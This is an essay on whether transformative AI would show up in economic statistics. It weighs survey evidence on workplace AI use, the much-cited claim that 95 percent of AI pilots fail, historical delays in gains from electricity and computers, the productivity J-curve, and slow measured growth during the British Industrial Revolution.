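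Humlum and Vestergaard also found changes that don't show up in the averages. In workplaces with active chatbot programs, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output or deciding how colleagues should use it. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed workers, but too few switched to raise the average. People who switch may be unusually ambitious or skilled, so AI may not explain all of the difference.

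### Time savings among European workers

In the newest large survey, which covers more recent AI, the ECB asked workers in the euro area in June 2026 about their use of the technology. EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026) reports that 56 percent of users said they completed more work with AI, and 47 percent said it improved the quality of their work. Users whose output had not increased most often attributed this to the extra time they spent reviewing what AI had produced.

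The share of workers who use AI on the job rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 41 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in 2026, according to Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe*. The median user reports saving three hours a week, or about 7.7 percent of working time. Only 48.8 percent of workers both use AI and save time with it, so the ECB estimates that AI saves about 3.8 percent of hours across the whole workforce (Cyprus Mail, *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study*, 2026).

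If workers had turned all the time they reported saving into extra output, output per hour would be about 4 percent higher, equal to nearly two years of growth at the American average. The total reported savings may be higher, because a few people save a great deal of time and the median does not reflect how much. But workers may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI, and the survey did not record how much time they spent checking the AI's work.

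Economists' estimates of how much AI could add to annual productivity growth over a decade range from 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points, according to Cyprus Mail, and separate ECB research puts the average gain for the euro area at about 0.35 points a year. A gain of 0.35 points could easily go unnoticed for several years. Even a gain of 3.4 points, which would be noticed sooner, would leave growth far below the 20 to 30 percent a year in Open Philanthropy's growth-based definition of transformative AI.

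## Failed company pilots and low returns on investment

The best-known null result about AI comes from company pilots, the small trials that firms run before deciding whether to adopt a tool. News reports in August 2025 that 95 percent of generative AI pilots were failing spooked investors, according to Fortune (2025). The figure comes from NANDA, an MIT project that develops ways for AI agents to work together. In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reported that companies had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI and that 95 percent of organizations were getting no return.

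### What the 95 percent figure counts

Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had disclosed publicly. Fortune instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. The researchers asked about pilots launched since January 2024, so the results mostly describe tools that ran on models from 2024 and early 2025.

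The 5 percent success rate is for tools built for a specific task, such as analyzing contracts, and it is a share of all organizations, not just those that ran a pilot. Sixty percent of organizations had looked into such a tool, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had successfully put one to use. So 80 percent had never run a pilot, and among the 20 percent that had, the success rate was 25 percent. The headlines wrongly described the 5 percent as a share of pilots, as did Challapally and colleagues in their own summary.

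The figure also leaves out general chatbots. Half of the organizations had piloted tools like ChatGPT and 40 percent had implemented them, so about four in five of those pilots led to implementation. But the researchers think chatbots mainly help individuals get more done and do little for a firm's profits.

Challapally and colleagues define success in two ways. Next to their chart, they count a tool as successful if users or executives credit it with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, they require that the firm deploy the tool beyond the pilot and have measurable targets for it. A tool that saved a legal team $20,000 a year might fail the first test, but its return would not be zero. BigDATAwire similarly objects that pilots without sustained profit gains count as failures even if they brought some benefit.

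Challapally and colleagues measured returns six months after each pilot. Large firms took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use, so some were probably still introducing their tools at that point. They acknowledge that the six-month measure may understate success.

The sample is also small. If the percentages refer to the 52 organizations, 5 percent is about three of them. Even in a random sample of 52, three successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 16 percent. This sample was not random, since it depended on who was willing to talk, and the figures come from interviews rather than company accounts.

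Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the researchers state the 95 percent figure without showing where it came from. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor, makes the same point, according to LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025). The objection is slightly unfair because the figure follows from the percentages in the chart, but Challapally and colleagues don't give the counts behind those percentages, so nobody can check them.

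Fortune partly defended the report. The magazine saw no sign that NANDA had skewed the results, and it noted that the consulting firm Capgemini had found in 2023 that 88 percent of AI pilots never reached regular use. Capgemini's figure measures something different, though, since a tool can reach regular use and still lose money.

Fortune also advised readers to consider the source. Challapally and colleagues conclude that companies need AI agents that remember and learn, and they list NANDA's own framework among the technologies that will help provide such agents. This gives them a reason to find existing tools inadequate, though they may still be right.

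The interviews support the narrower claim that few of these firms had a custom AI tool that had clearly paid off by early 2025. They don't show that the average return was zero, because a firm can profit even when 95 percent of its pilots fail. If a firm runs 20 pilots at $100,000 each and only one succeeds, saving $3 million, the firm comes out $1 million ahead.

### What other surveys found

Other surveys have produced success rates from 3 percent to about 75 percent, largely because they ask different questions. The high figure is the share of senior decision-makers at large American companies who reported positive returns on generative AI in *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), a survey by Wharton Human-AI Research and the analytics consultancy GBK Collective. The survey covered more than 800 people, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025). However, *Accountable Acceleration* lists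 productivity and throughput, along with profitability, among the measures of return that leaders track, so a firm could report a positive return without having made any money. Some respondents had probably also approved the spending they were judging.

In late 2025, PwC (2026) asked 4,454 chief executives how AI had affected their revenue and costs. Thirty percent said AI had raised revenue over the past year and 26 percent said it had lowered costs, while 56 percent had seen neither benefit. Twenty-two percent said AI had raised costs.

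In May and June 2026, PwC (2026) resurveyed 351 of the same executives. About a third reported higher revenue, lower costs or both from AI, which PwC considers little changed. But about half of the executives reported a different effect (positive, neutral or negative) than they had eight months earlier. Either AI's effect on individual firms is very unstable or the executives are partly guessing.

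McKinsey's survey is more useful here because it covers fairly recent AI and allows a comparison with the year before. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Eighty percent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent attributed any of their organization's operating profit to it. Just 6 percent attributed at least 5 percent of profit to AI and called its impact significant. The share reporting any profit from AI was about the same as in 2025, although the share of large organizations using AI agents at scale rose from 27 to 40 percent over the same year.

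Productivity can rise without a lasting increase in profit, though. If one accounting firm uses AI to halve the cost of preparing a tax return, its profit rises. If its competitors all do the same, the firms may cut their fees until profits are back where they started. Productivity has still risen, but the clients get the benefit.

The figure most often quoted alongside NANDA's comes from S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025). The share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects before regular use rose from 17 to 42 percent in a year. Fortune misreported the 42 percent as the share of pilots abandoned, which was 46 percent at the average company.

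The answers date from October and November 2024. Seventy-six percent of organizations said generative AI had helped with revenue growth, and 74 percent said it had helped manage costs. But 46 percent saw no strong benefit in any of seven areas, including efficiency and customer satisfaction.

The lowest figure, and one of the newest, comes from the research and advisory firm Gartner. In October 2026, it reported that only 3 percent of organizations had achieved their "desired cost savings" through productivity gains, according to Kelly (2026), in *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point*. The figure depends on how much each organization hoped to save, so a firm that wanted to cut costs by 20 percent and managed 10 percent would presumably count among the other 97 percent.

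A month earlier, Gartner (2026) had published a much more favorable result, with "high performers" reporting positive returns on 81 percent of their AI projects. As TechInformed points out, Gartner did not say how large a return had to be to count as positive. Its definition of a high performer also includes regularly reassessing projects and moving money away from those that do badly, which raises the success rate among the projects that remain.

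### How often ordinary IT projects fail

Long before generative AI, technology projects often failed. In its 1994 CHAOS report, the Standish Group, an IT research firm, found that companies cancelled about 31 percent of software projects. Another 53 percent ran late, went over budget or lacked planned features, and only 16 percent went to plan.

These numbers depend on how realistic the plans were. They also aren't directly comparable with the 46 percent of AI trials that companies scrapped in S&P Global's survey, because firms run trials of things they would never fund as full projects. Still, American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, and economists give computers much of the credit. A forecaster in 1994 who concluded from the failure rate that computers would do little for productivity would have been wrong within a few years.

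### Why the AI projects failed

A forecaster should care less about how many pilots failed than about why, because only a model's inability to do the work bears directly on AI's capabilities. The reported causes sort roughly as follows, depending on whether the model fell short or the firm failed to fit it in:

| Reported cause | Source | What fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about accuracy or output quality | Challapally and colleagues; S&P Global | Model |
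| AI doesn't learn from feedback or breaks on unusual cases | Challapally and colleagues | Model |
| Staff resist new tools | Challapally and colleagues; S&P Global | Firm |
| Skill shortages, privacy and security worries | S&P Global | Firm |
| Firm hasn't redesigned its work around AI | Tinkoff and colleagues | Firm |
| Cost | S&P Global; Tinkoff and colleagues | Either |

Another problem on the firm's side is unclear goals, which have led more than half of firms to abandon AI projects, according to *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026).

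Cost could go in either group. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI. We can infer little about the model if the cause was a tight budget, but a model that costs much more than a person would fail Karnofsky's jobs test.

Most of the surveys emphasize the firms' shortcomings more than the models'. Tara Balakrishnan, one of the McKinsey authors, thinks the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change." Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's high performers had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of other respondents. The redesign may be why the high performers earn more from AI, but firms whose AI works well also have more reason to reorganize around it.

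Advisers tend to recommend what they sell. McKinsey recommends redesigning work, PwC recommends building "AI foundations" across the company, and Gartner recommends tracking returns more carefully. Each firm sells help with what it recommends. Consultants can reorganize a client's department, but they can't make the AI model more capable.

Some of the labels are also misleading. Employees may resist a tool because it makes mistakes, so a failure blamed on staff resistance may be a problem with the tool rather than the firm. In NANDA's interviews, the people most skeptical of their company's AI tools were often heavy users of ChatGPT. One corporate lawyer's organization had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafting because it produced better work. The vendor claimed its tool used the same underlying technology. If so, the model was good enough for this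 work and the vendor had built a poor product around it.

For sensitive contracts, however, the lawyer wouldn't rely on ChatGPT either, because it didn't remember clients' preferences and kept repeating its mistakes. Challapally and colleagues call this the "learning gap" and deny that model quality separates successful firms from the rest. But an inability to learn on the job is itself a limit on what AI can do. When the researchers asked whether people would give a task to AI or a junior colleague, 70 percent preferred AI for quick tasks such as emails and summaries, but 90 percent preferred the human for complex projects lasting several weeks.

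### Whether a capable AI worker would need fitting in

One could object that a firm's difficulties in adopting AI, and not only the model's errors, are evidence that AI is not yet very capable. A good new employee reads the old files, asks colleagues questions and learns what the clients like, without needing custom software or a redesigned department. If an AI worker could do the same, most of these difficulties would disappear.

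One way to tell whether a failed pilot shows a limit of the AI is to ask whether a competent remote worker would have succeeded with the same task, access and instructions. Suppose an AI tool for processing invoices fails because nobody has written down how to handle the exceptions. A human bookkeeper would have asked colleagues and learned how, so the failure shows a gap in the AI's abilities, even if the firm blames poor integration. But if the pilot fails because the legal department won't release the invoices, the bookkeeper would have failed too, and the failure isn't evidence about the AI's abilities.

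The objection is therefore right about missing context, poor integration and the need for constant customization, but much weaker on privacy rules, legal permission and unclear goals. An excellent employee might help managers clarify their goals, but couldn't make them agree. Firms would also have to adapt the contracts, insurance and supervision they use for human workers to cover AI. People disagree about how quickly firms would do this for a very capable AI worker.

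Even if the objection were entirely right, the failed pilots would be better evidence about present AI than about how soon it will improve. They suggest that the AI of 2024 and early 2025 could not start a job the way a new employee can, and so was not Cotra's "virtual human".

McKinsey's flat profit figures are somewhat stronger evidence because they cover newer tools, but 60 percent of large organizations were still not using agents at scale. The failures would count heavily against an early transformation only if they showed that the missing abilities will be hard to build, and a company that abandons a pilot has learned only that one product, running on one generation of models, wasn't worth keeping.

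## Why large gains can be slow to appear in the statistics

Many firms have bought AI tools without reorganizing their work around them. If reorganizing takes years, a very valuable technology could leave national output almost unchanged for a long time, and the visibility premise would be false. Economists who hold this view usually point to computers and electric motors, both of which took decades to raise productivity noticeably.

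### Computers and electric motors

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox. According to *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson 2016), American labor productivity grew by 2.7 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 1.6 percent a year from 1974 to 1994, while computers were spreading. Growth rose to 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, starting about 24 years after the microprocessor was introduced.

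One simple explanation is that computers were a small share of the economy's equipment. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, lists this first among the common answers. Even a very useful input adds little to national growth while its share is small. The economic historian Paul David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, cites an estimate for 1987 to 1993. Computer hardware earned about 0.9 percent of GDP and grew by about 17 percent a year, so it added roughly 0.15 percentage points to annual growth (0.9 percent × 17 percent). Software added about another 0.1 points.

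But this doesn't explain why productivity growth had slowed, and David thinks another part of the answer is that firms need a long time to reorganize around a new technology. He made this argument in a 1990 paper, using electricity as his example. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors supplied less than half a percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and by 1899 only about 5 percent. The share passed 50 percent around 1919 and reached nearly 80 percent in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). For about three decades before 1919, TFP in manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year. In the 1920s it grew by more than 5 percent a year.

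Much of the delay in gains from electrification came from the design of factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through overhead shafts and belts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers gradually replaced this system with electric motors on individual machines. At first, many used a motor to turn a section of the old shafting, which saved little because the factory's layout stayed the same.

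Once each machine had its own motor, a manufacturer no longer needed the shafts. The factory could be a light, single-story building with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could change its equipment without stopping the others. But these benefits usually required a new factory, and it rarely made sense to scrap an old one that still worked. Electricity from the regional utilities also did not become much cheaper until after 1914–1917.

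Software companies may be at a similar stage with AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. Human code review limited the gains from AI agents, because reviews took longer and led to more revisions. To get the full benefit, firms will have to change how they review code.

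Economic historians disagree about how much electricity contributed to the 1920s boom. David and Wright attribute part of the boom to the labor market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use workers better. The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), doubts that any particular technology was responsible. Productivity growth was spread across many sectors, and he thinks America's tolerance for new businesses displacing old ones may explain it better. But growth would also be broad if every industry was adopting the same technology. Industries that electrified more also increased their output per unit of capital more, which somewhat favors David and Wright.

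### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing also distorts the statistics while it happens. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out that a new general-purpose technology requires heavy investment in things like new procedures and training, which national accounts measure poorly. Statisticians count an excavator that a firm buys as part of the economy's output, but if the firm's own employees spend a year working out better procedures, statisticians count their hours as labor and usually don't count the procedures as output.

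Suppose an accounting firm has 100 employees, who each prepare $100,000 worth of tax returns a year. In years 1 and 2, ten of them redesign the firm's procedures around AI instead of preparing returns. Recorded output falls from $10 million to $9 million a year while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. But if the new procedures are worth the $1 million a year they cost to develop, the firm is still producing $10 million of value a year.

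In year 3, all 100 employees go back to preparing returns, and the new procedures help them produce $11 million worth. Measured productivity is 10 percent higher than at the start. This overstates the gain because the firm is also using an asset that cost $2 million, which nobody counted as an input. If a year's use of that asset is worth $0.5 million, total inputs rise from $10 million to $10.5 million, and true productivity rises by only about 5 percent.

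| Year | Recorded output | Uncounted investment | Uncounted input | Measured TFP | True TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10m | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | $9m | $1m | – | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | $9m | $1m | – | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | $11m | – | $0.5m | 110 | 105 |

Measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. Between years 2 and 3 it jumps by 22 percent, although true productivity rises by only 5 percent. In year 2 the measurements would therefore suggest that AI was harming the firm, and the jump that follows would make AI look far more powerful than it is.

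There is some evidence of this delay among firms adopting AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data from 2025 showing that early adopters of industrial AI suffered production disruptions in the short run, and that most of them improved in the medium term.

The J-curve can explain only a limited amount of missing growth, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software would make American TFP at the end of 2017 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. Even if that whole gap had opened up within 20 years, official growth would have been too low by only about 0.7 percentage points a year.

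Uncounted investment can't hide more output than firms put into it. For a 10 percent productivity gain to stay hidden, firms would have to devote about a tenth of their work to reorganizing. Few seem to be doing that much, since firms in the surveys mostly report subscriptions and light use. So the J-curve probably isn't hiding large gains from AI today. More likely, most firms haven't begun the work that would produce them.

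### Free services and better quality

Statisticians can also miss the benefits. If somebody uses a free chatbot to draft a will instead of paying a lawyer $500, recorded output falls by $500 even though the person still gets a will. *AI and the Economy* (2026) adds that improvements in quality, convenience and personalization are hard to measure. David gives an example from before AI, when computers allowed airlines to offer 24-hour telephone desks. Travelers liked the desks, but the airlines' measured output did not include this benefit.

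The economist Brad DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, describes how AI could even lower measured productivity. To sell a product, Amazon already needs a website, a warehouse and a truck. If it adds an AI assistant, it will also need data centers and AI programmers. Customers may find shopping much more pleasant, but if they buy the same things as before, the accounts will show more inputs and no more output.

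The best evidence against relying on this argument comes from the last time economists made it, after American productivity growth slowed in the years following 2004. Some suggested that free services such as Google were hiding the true growth. Syverson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, tested the idea. Chicago Booth's *Has American productivity really slowed* reports that output in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion, or 15 percent, higher without the slowdown. The largest estimate of what people gained from free online services was less than a third of that. Productivity growth also slowed in dozens of other countries, and the slowdown was no worse where people used digital technology more.

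Syverson's test was about the internet, so it doesn't show that AI's uncounted benefits from free services and better quality are small. But to hide one percentage point of growth a year for five years, those benefits would have to reach about 5 percent of national output, which is more than the largest estimate for all free internet services in 2015.

### When an appeal to delay means something

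The delay argument is more serious, but it can be used to explain away almost any disappointing result. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) calls delay the "definitive answer" to people who ask where the returns on AI are, and notes that the lag for major technologies can last 20 to 30 years. If that lag began with ChatGPT's launch in 2022, no productivity figure before the 2040s could be evidence against large gains from AI.

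Comparisons with electricity and computers also have a selection problem, because those technologies are famous for having eventually raised productivity. A technology that was never going to raise productivity would have shown no gains in its early years either. Atomic energy came with promises of electricity too cheap to meter, and a defender in the 1960s could have said that factories had been slow to adopt electric motors too.

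David used electricity to argue that in 1990 it was too soon to be disappointed in computers, but he denied that the comparison could predict whether or when productivity would surge. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Unpacking the AI-Productivity Paradox* goes further and claims that slow productivity growth "says nothing about future productivity growth." If that were true, slow growth would be no reason for optimism either, and the case for AI would have to rest entirely on other evidence.

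The claim that AI's productivity gains are delayed becomes testable once it specifies when they should appear. *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) predicts that AI will take five to eight years to show up clearly in the productivity data, compared with about fifteen for computers. Messer founded an AI company and so has an interest in the answer. Testing the prediction also requires a starting date. If we count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the gains should appear between late 2027 and late 2030.

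If the need to reorganize is delaying the gains from AI, firms that have reorganized should already be ahead of firms that have only bought subscriptions. Something similar happened with computers. Studies in the 1990s found that computers seemed to earn firms surprisingly high returns, but David reports that most of the excess disappeared once researchers also counted the firms' investments in training, reorganization and skilled staff. McKinsey's high performers fit the same pattern, though it isn't clear whether redesigning their work caused their success.

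### Delay as an argument for slow change

If the history of electricity explains why AI hasn't yet raised productivity growth, it also suggests that change will be slow. AI's gains would show up around 2046 if they took as long as those from computers, and around 2060 if they took as long as those from electricity. Even then, they might not be dramatic. David and Wright cite an estimate that TFP in the American private economy grew by about 22 percent over the 1920s, or 2 percent a year. That was an exceptional decade, but growth was still far below the 20 to 30 percent a year in Open Philanthropy's growth-based definition of transformative AI.

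Several people who stress delay expect slow change. DeLong agrees with an estimate that current AI will raise American GDP by a total of about 1 percent over a decade. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, and says pessimism about the models is not the reason. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect rapid progress in AI but slow effects. None of them would be surprised by a null result today or by the absence of a transformation in five years.

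A forecaster who expects transformative AI within a few years may cite the history of electricity to explain today's productivity figures. If so, they also need to explain why the same delay won't hold up the transformation.

### Whether capable AI would spread quickly

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues against people with short timelines and dismisses slow diffusion as "cope for missing capabilities." Companies hire people all the time, and he argues that AI workers as able as people would be easier to take on. They could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes and share what they learned with their copies. Hiring a person is also a gamble, because it is hard to tell in advance who is good, whereas a company that already had one good AI worker could just run another copy.

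Patel borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes. Skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy right away, without waiting decades for it to reorganize around them, and AI with the same abilities could do so too. He concludes that if companies aren't taking on AI as they take on these immigrants, AI can't yet do what these people do.

Patel's example of what is missing comes from a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a type of immune cell or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argues that each lab prepares its slides differently, and that most jobs contain many such small tasks that change from day to day. A person learns them on the job, but someone would have to train the model for each one.

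The blogger daveshap answers Patel that companies are slow to change whatever the technology can do, blaming the "inertia of the enterprise" rather than the models' intelligence. This is not very convincing by itself, because the same companies hire people every week. Legal barriers are a better explanation, as with the failed pilots, since even an excellent immigrant surgeon can't operate without a license. Hiring is also a smaller change than replacing a whole department at once, because most new hires fill jobs that already exist. Capable AI could help plan the larger change, though, which electric motors could not do when factories reorganized around them.

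Patel's argument is strongest for office work that needs no license. In that work, slow adoption is good evidence that the AI of 2025 could not replace a typical employee. But slow adoption, like the failed pilots, is much weaker evidence about how soon AI will gain the missing abilities. Patel now expects them much sooner than he did in 2025.

The argument suggests that the delay D between valuable AI existing and its effects appearing in output depends on the kind of AI. Businesses may need years to reorganize around AI that assists people, but very little reorganization to use AI that can take over a whole job. Suppose very good assistants arrive three years before transformative AI, but their effects take eight years to appear in the statistics. The statistics would then give no warning of transformative AI, even if the effects of AI workers appeared within a year of their arrival.

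A skeptic can reply that some whole jobs are much easier than others. If AI that could replace an accountant were two years away, AI that could replace a data-entry clerk should probably exist already, and by Patel's reasoning it should be spreading fast. Employment and output in the simplest office jobs would then be a better place to look for early signs than national productivity.

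## Slow measured growth in the British Industrial Revolution

Karnofsky defined transformative AI by comparing it to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If skeptics are right that such transformations generally show up in economic data while they are happening, British output should have grown noticeably faster during the Industrial Revolution, roughly 1760 to 1830. Economic historians used to think it had, but most now think growth sped up only gradually.

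### How historians lowered the estimates

Nobody compiled annual GDP figures in 1800, so historians have had to reconstruct them. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates in which British output surged after 1800. They took the nation's money income in certain years and used a price index to remove the effect of changing prices, so their results depended heavily on the choice of index. If money income rises by 50 percent while prices fall by 25 percent, real output doubles, but if prices fall by only 10 percent, it rises by two-thirds.

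Antràs and Voth recount in *Productivity Growth during the English Industrial Revolution* (2000) how two economic historians overturned these estimates. Nicholas Crafts found that Deane and Cole had exaggerated growth by using an unsuitable price index. Knick Harley found that a 1955 index of industrial production gave far too much weight to cotton, the period's most spectacular industry. Harley recalls in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium* (2019) that the two worked independently until they discussed their results in Oxford in 1982. They published a joint version in 1992.

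The table shows how the estimates, in percent a year, have changed. Charles Feinstein calculated the TFP figures in the first row from Deane and Cole's output estimates. The last row comes from *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019), which uses newer output estimates by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues.

| Estimate | Output, 1760–1800 | Output, 1800–1830 | TFP, 1760–1800 | TFP, 1800–1830 |
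|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein (1981) | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Crafts (1985) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Crafts and Harley (1992) | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Crafts (2019) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On the 2019 figures, TFP grew by 0.19 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, hardly faster than the 0.15 percent a year between 1700 and 1760. Output per hour grew by about 0.3 percent a year, a seventh of the recent American rate. TFP growth rose to about 0.5 percent a year between 1830 and 1856 and did not pass 1 percent until the period that began in 1856.

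Two other methods avoid the disputed output figures. One, used by Antràs and Voth, estimates TFP growth from wages, profits and rents. When an economy becomes more efficient, it can pay more for the same labor, capital and land, so TFP growth should equal the average growth of these payments, weighted by each one's share of national income. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) reports that from 1800 to 1830 real wages grew by 0.59 percent a year, the profit rate fell by 0.21 percent a year and land rents grew by 1.60 percent a year. With income shares of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 for labor, capital and land, TFP growth comes to 0.54 percent a year, which is higher than the 2019 estimate but well below Feinstein's 1.3 percent. Antràs and Voth's estimate for 1770 to 1800 is close to zero.

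*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses wages and population back to 1250 to estimate productivity growth. Before 1600, wages fell whenever the population grew, because more people had to work the same land. In the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which suggests that productivity was growing. The paper estimates that productivity grew 2 percent *per decade* from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. The second figure assumes that land became less important to production as industry grew. Without that assumption, the paper would find a much sharper acceleration around 1810.

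### Objections to the revision

Antràs and Voth also summarize the critics. Berg and Hudson distrust national totals altogether and think the revolutionary changes were in areas such as regional specialization, the organization of work, and the labor of women and children. Cuenca Esteban used customs records of cotton prices to argue that cotton output, and therefore total output, grew faster than Crafts and Harley believed, but he did not convince most other scholars.

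Temin's objection is based on trade. If only a few industries such as cotton and iron had become more efficient, Britain should have specialized in them and imported most other manufactured goods. Instead it kept exporting most of those goods, which suggests progress was broader. Crafts and Harley replied that a more flexible model of trade can produce the same pattern even if progress was concentrated in a few industries.

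Some later evidence favors the critics. Newer employment data led Crafts to conclude that labor productivity in industry grew faster than the research of the 1980s had implied, though still more slowly than older writers had claimed. But if working hours rose as much between 1760 and 1800 as Voth estimates, output per hour fell over that period.

All these numbers are uncertain. Feinstein admitted that his estimates of investment rested on "conjecture and speculation." But slow growth before 1830 is a fairly safe conclusion, because methods that use quite different data give the same result. If Berg and Hudson are right that much of the transformation took forms that output totals do not measure, the visibility premise is even weaker.

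### Why the cotton boom barely moved the total

An industry's contribution to national growth is its share of output multiplied by its growth rate. Cotton, like computers at first, was too small a share of output to add much, however fast it grew.

Britain's raw cotton imports rose from 6.8 million pounds in 1780 to 56 million in 1800 (Spartacus Educational, *Cotton Industry*), or about 11 percent a year. Mooflife's *British Textile Industry Cotton Usage* puts cotton's share of value added at 2.6 percent in 1760 and 22 percent in 1831. These are almost certainly shares of industry, not of the whole economy, because textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 percent of British workers even in 1851. Industry employed about 34 percent of workers in 1759 and 42 percent in 1831 (Crafts 2014, *Industrialization*). If industry's share of output was similar to its share of employment,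 cotton made up roughly 0.9 percent of the economy in 1760 and 9 percent in 1831.

If cotton had made up 1 percent of the economy in the 1780s and grown by 11 percent a year while everything else grew by 1 percent, total growth would have been 1.1 percent a year (0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1). If cotton had grown no faster than the rest, the total would have been 1.0 percent, so a famous boom would have raised national growth by only a tenth of a point. By 1831, when cotton's share was 9 percent, it would have contributed more than half a point even if its growth had slowed to 6 percent a year.

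The same arithmetic shows why Harley's correction mattered. If a historian wrongly gave cotton a weight of 5 percent in the 1780s, its apparent contribution would rise from 0.11 points to 0.55.

Falling costs also held down cotton's share of the economy. According to Harley, the relative price of a standard piece of calico in the late 1820s was about a fifth of its early-1780s level, so the value of the industry's output rose much more slowly than the amount of cloth. Britain exported much of the cloth, so foreign customers got part of the benefit.

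### Steam power before 1850

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts reports in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) that steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, when steam engines were only about 1.5 percent of its capital. Between 1800 and 1830, steam power per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, but income from the engines was only about 0.4 percent of national income. Multiplying these two figures gives steam's contribution to productivity growth, about 0.02 percentage points a year.

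Crafts's 2020 paper gives these figures for the whole period, with railways included:

| | 1760–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1850 | 1850–1870 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points steam added to annual labor productivity growth | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Steam's effect peaked nearly a century after Watt's patent, a much longer delay than for electricity or computers. The early engines used too much coal to be worth buying for most purposes. In a Lancashire textile mill, steam power cost about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830, before high-pressure engines cut the cost to £8 by 1870. The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as factories clustering in cities. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850 and possibly important afterward, so counting them would probably make the delay look even longer.

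### Workers' pay

Wages were no better a guide. The economic historian Robert Allen coined the term "Engels' pause" for the early decades of the nineteenth century, when workers' pay lagged behind output. He estimated that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840. People usually quote a 12 percent rise in real wages over the same period, though Allen's own cost-of-living index gives 18 percent.

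In the 2020 paper, Crafts accepts that there was a gap but finds it was smaller. Using Allen's wage series and the newer output estimates, he finds that output per worker rose by 44 percent between 1770 and 1840 and real wages by 27 percent. He also disputes Allen's finding that labor's share of national income fell sharply. Much of the remaining gap arose because the prices of Britain's manufactured exports fell relative to the prices of the things workers bought.

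Rapid population growth also held wages down. Crafts calculates that population growth as fast as that of 1770 to 1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries. Instead, real wages rose by 12 percent over those years. The wage figures alone show this small gain but not the large fall that Britain avoided.

Some occupations changed much more than the average. When machines made yarn cheap, handloom weavers' weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then power looms replaced them. By 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence, and their numbers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

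### What the comparison says about AI

A skeptic in 1800 who had today's estimates of British growth and believed the visibility premise would have concluded that no economic transformation was close. The skeptic would have been wrong about the technology, because the spinning machines and steam engines that went on to transform Britain already existed. But the conclusion would have been a good forecast of output, since growth remained modest for another thirty years.

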